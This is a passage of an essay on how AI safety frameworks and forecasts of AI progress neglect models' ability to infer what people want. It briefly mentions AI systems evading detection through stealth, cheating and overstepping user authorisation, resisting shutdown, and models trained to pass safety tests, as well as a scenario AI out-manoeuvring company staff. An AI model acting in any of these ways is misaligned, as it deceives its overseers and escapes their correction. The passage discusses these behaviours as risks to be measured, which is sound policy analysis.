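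Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a useful example because it covers manipulation as well as technical skills. According to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), the framework has five critical levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and two lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. The table matches each level to the closest of the three routes, though Google does not classify them this way.

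| Ability | Level | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Critical and tracked | Misuse |
| Helping with high-impact cyberattacks | Critical | Misuse |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical, but exploratory | Misuse |
| Substantially accelerating AI development | Critical | Any, through faster progress |
| Fully automating AI research teams | Critical | Any, through faster progress |
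| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Manipulation by the system |

Google added manipulation to its AI risk document in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers capabilities that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The main concern is therefore a person who uses a persuasive model against other people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

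The manipulation threshold measures a model's effect on people rather than its understanding of them. Persuasion may need little insight into the listener, so a model could reach the threshold while its social understanding is still poor.

Google's framework has no threshold for intent inference. The Gemini 4 Argon report examines cheating and overreach (going beyond what the user authorised) in a separate alignment assessment. That is a reasonable place to examine whether a model respects people's wishes, but it leaves open whether the model understood them.

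Other documents show a similar pattern. METR's draft example framework, based mainly on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, lists four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as a separate threat.

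One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on the pace of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating that research. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones. But the evidence for the speedup comes mostly from well-specified tasks, which reveal little about social understanding.

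How thresholds work may explain why intent inference is missing. A threshold normally triggers safeguards when an ability becomes too strong, but intent inference is dangerous when it is too weak. A rule to limit accidents would need to set a minimum level of intent inference that rises with technical skill. In the toy model, keeping accident risk at or below 0.2 requires a U of at least 0.5 when T is 0.4, 0.75 when T is 0.8, and 0.8 when T is 1.

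Such a minimum would be hard to set. Different tests of intent inference rank models differently, and developers could train models to pass whichever test the rule used. A simpler version would test an agent on the same tasks with complete and incomplete instructions, then restrict what it may do unsupervised if its success rate or compliance with limits drops too much when instructions are incomplete.

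### What recent forecasts rest on

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of AI progress. Its updates during 2026 relied almost entirely on technical evidence.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) called METR's coding time horizon the best individual piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding. It forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon this would require from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change brings the date forward by about six months.

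By August, the group considered this method seriously flawed because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 and an Automated Coder's at 20, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028 for an Automated Coder.

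All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But time horizons and uplift both measure coding, so they aren't fully independent. Only revenue might partly reflect social understanding, because customers pay more for a model that can work out what they need, but it also reflects prices, marketing and many other things.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much shorter timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's current acceleration, and the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

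The new target is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

| What the method uses | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Research taste, or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
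| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

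None of these methods measures social understanding. That may not matter much for this target, because a company can automate much of its research with systems that code well and choose good experiments, even if they are poor at reading people.

Four of the six methods also depend on evidence about one company, Anthropic, either directly or through METR's assessment. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of the company's own AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

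Judgement is a more immediate concern for the forecast than social skill. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

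Designing a useful test for a researcher partly requires working out what they need, so poor intent inference may have contributed to the first result. It could equally reflect a lack of good ideas. Both results measure current performance, so they don't show that judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

Social understanding matters much more for the group's other forecast. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That work includes managing staff, teaching and negotiating, so they are partly predicting social understanding, although none of the evidence they extrapolate from measures it.

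The forecast could still be right if automated researchers quickly fix whatever AI is bad at. *AI 2027* works this way. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes a passage from it, set in November 2027, in which an AI called Agent-5 becomes "better at internal corporate politics than any group of humans". Agent-5 acquires this skill through general intelligence and access to the company's messages and emails, so nobody has to train political skill separately.

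That may underestimate how much social learning depends on people. An automated researcher can run a program's tests thousands of times in a day, but it still has to wait for a customer to discover a double charge. Experiments on persuasion need human participants, and some of their results take months to appear. However, developers already have records of millions of conversations, and faster research could yield ways to learn more from them.

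If social understanding fell behind technical capabilities, AI that can do all white-collar work would arrive later than technical trends suggest. The risk of misuse would not be delayed, and accidents would become more common as companies gave more work to systems that still misunderstood what they wanted.
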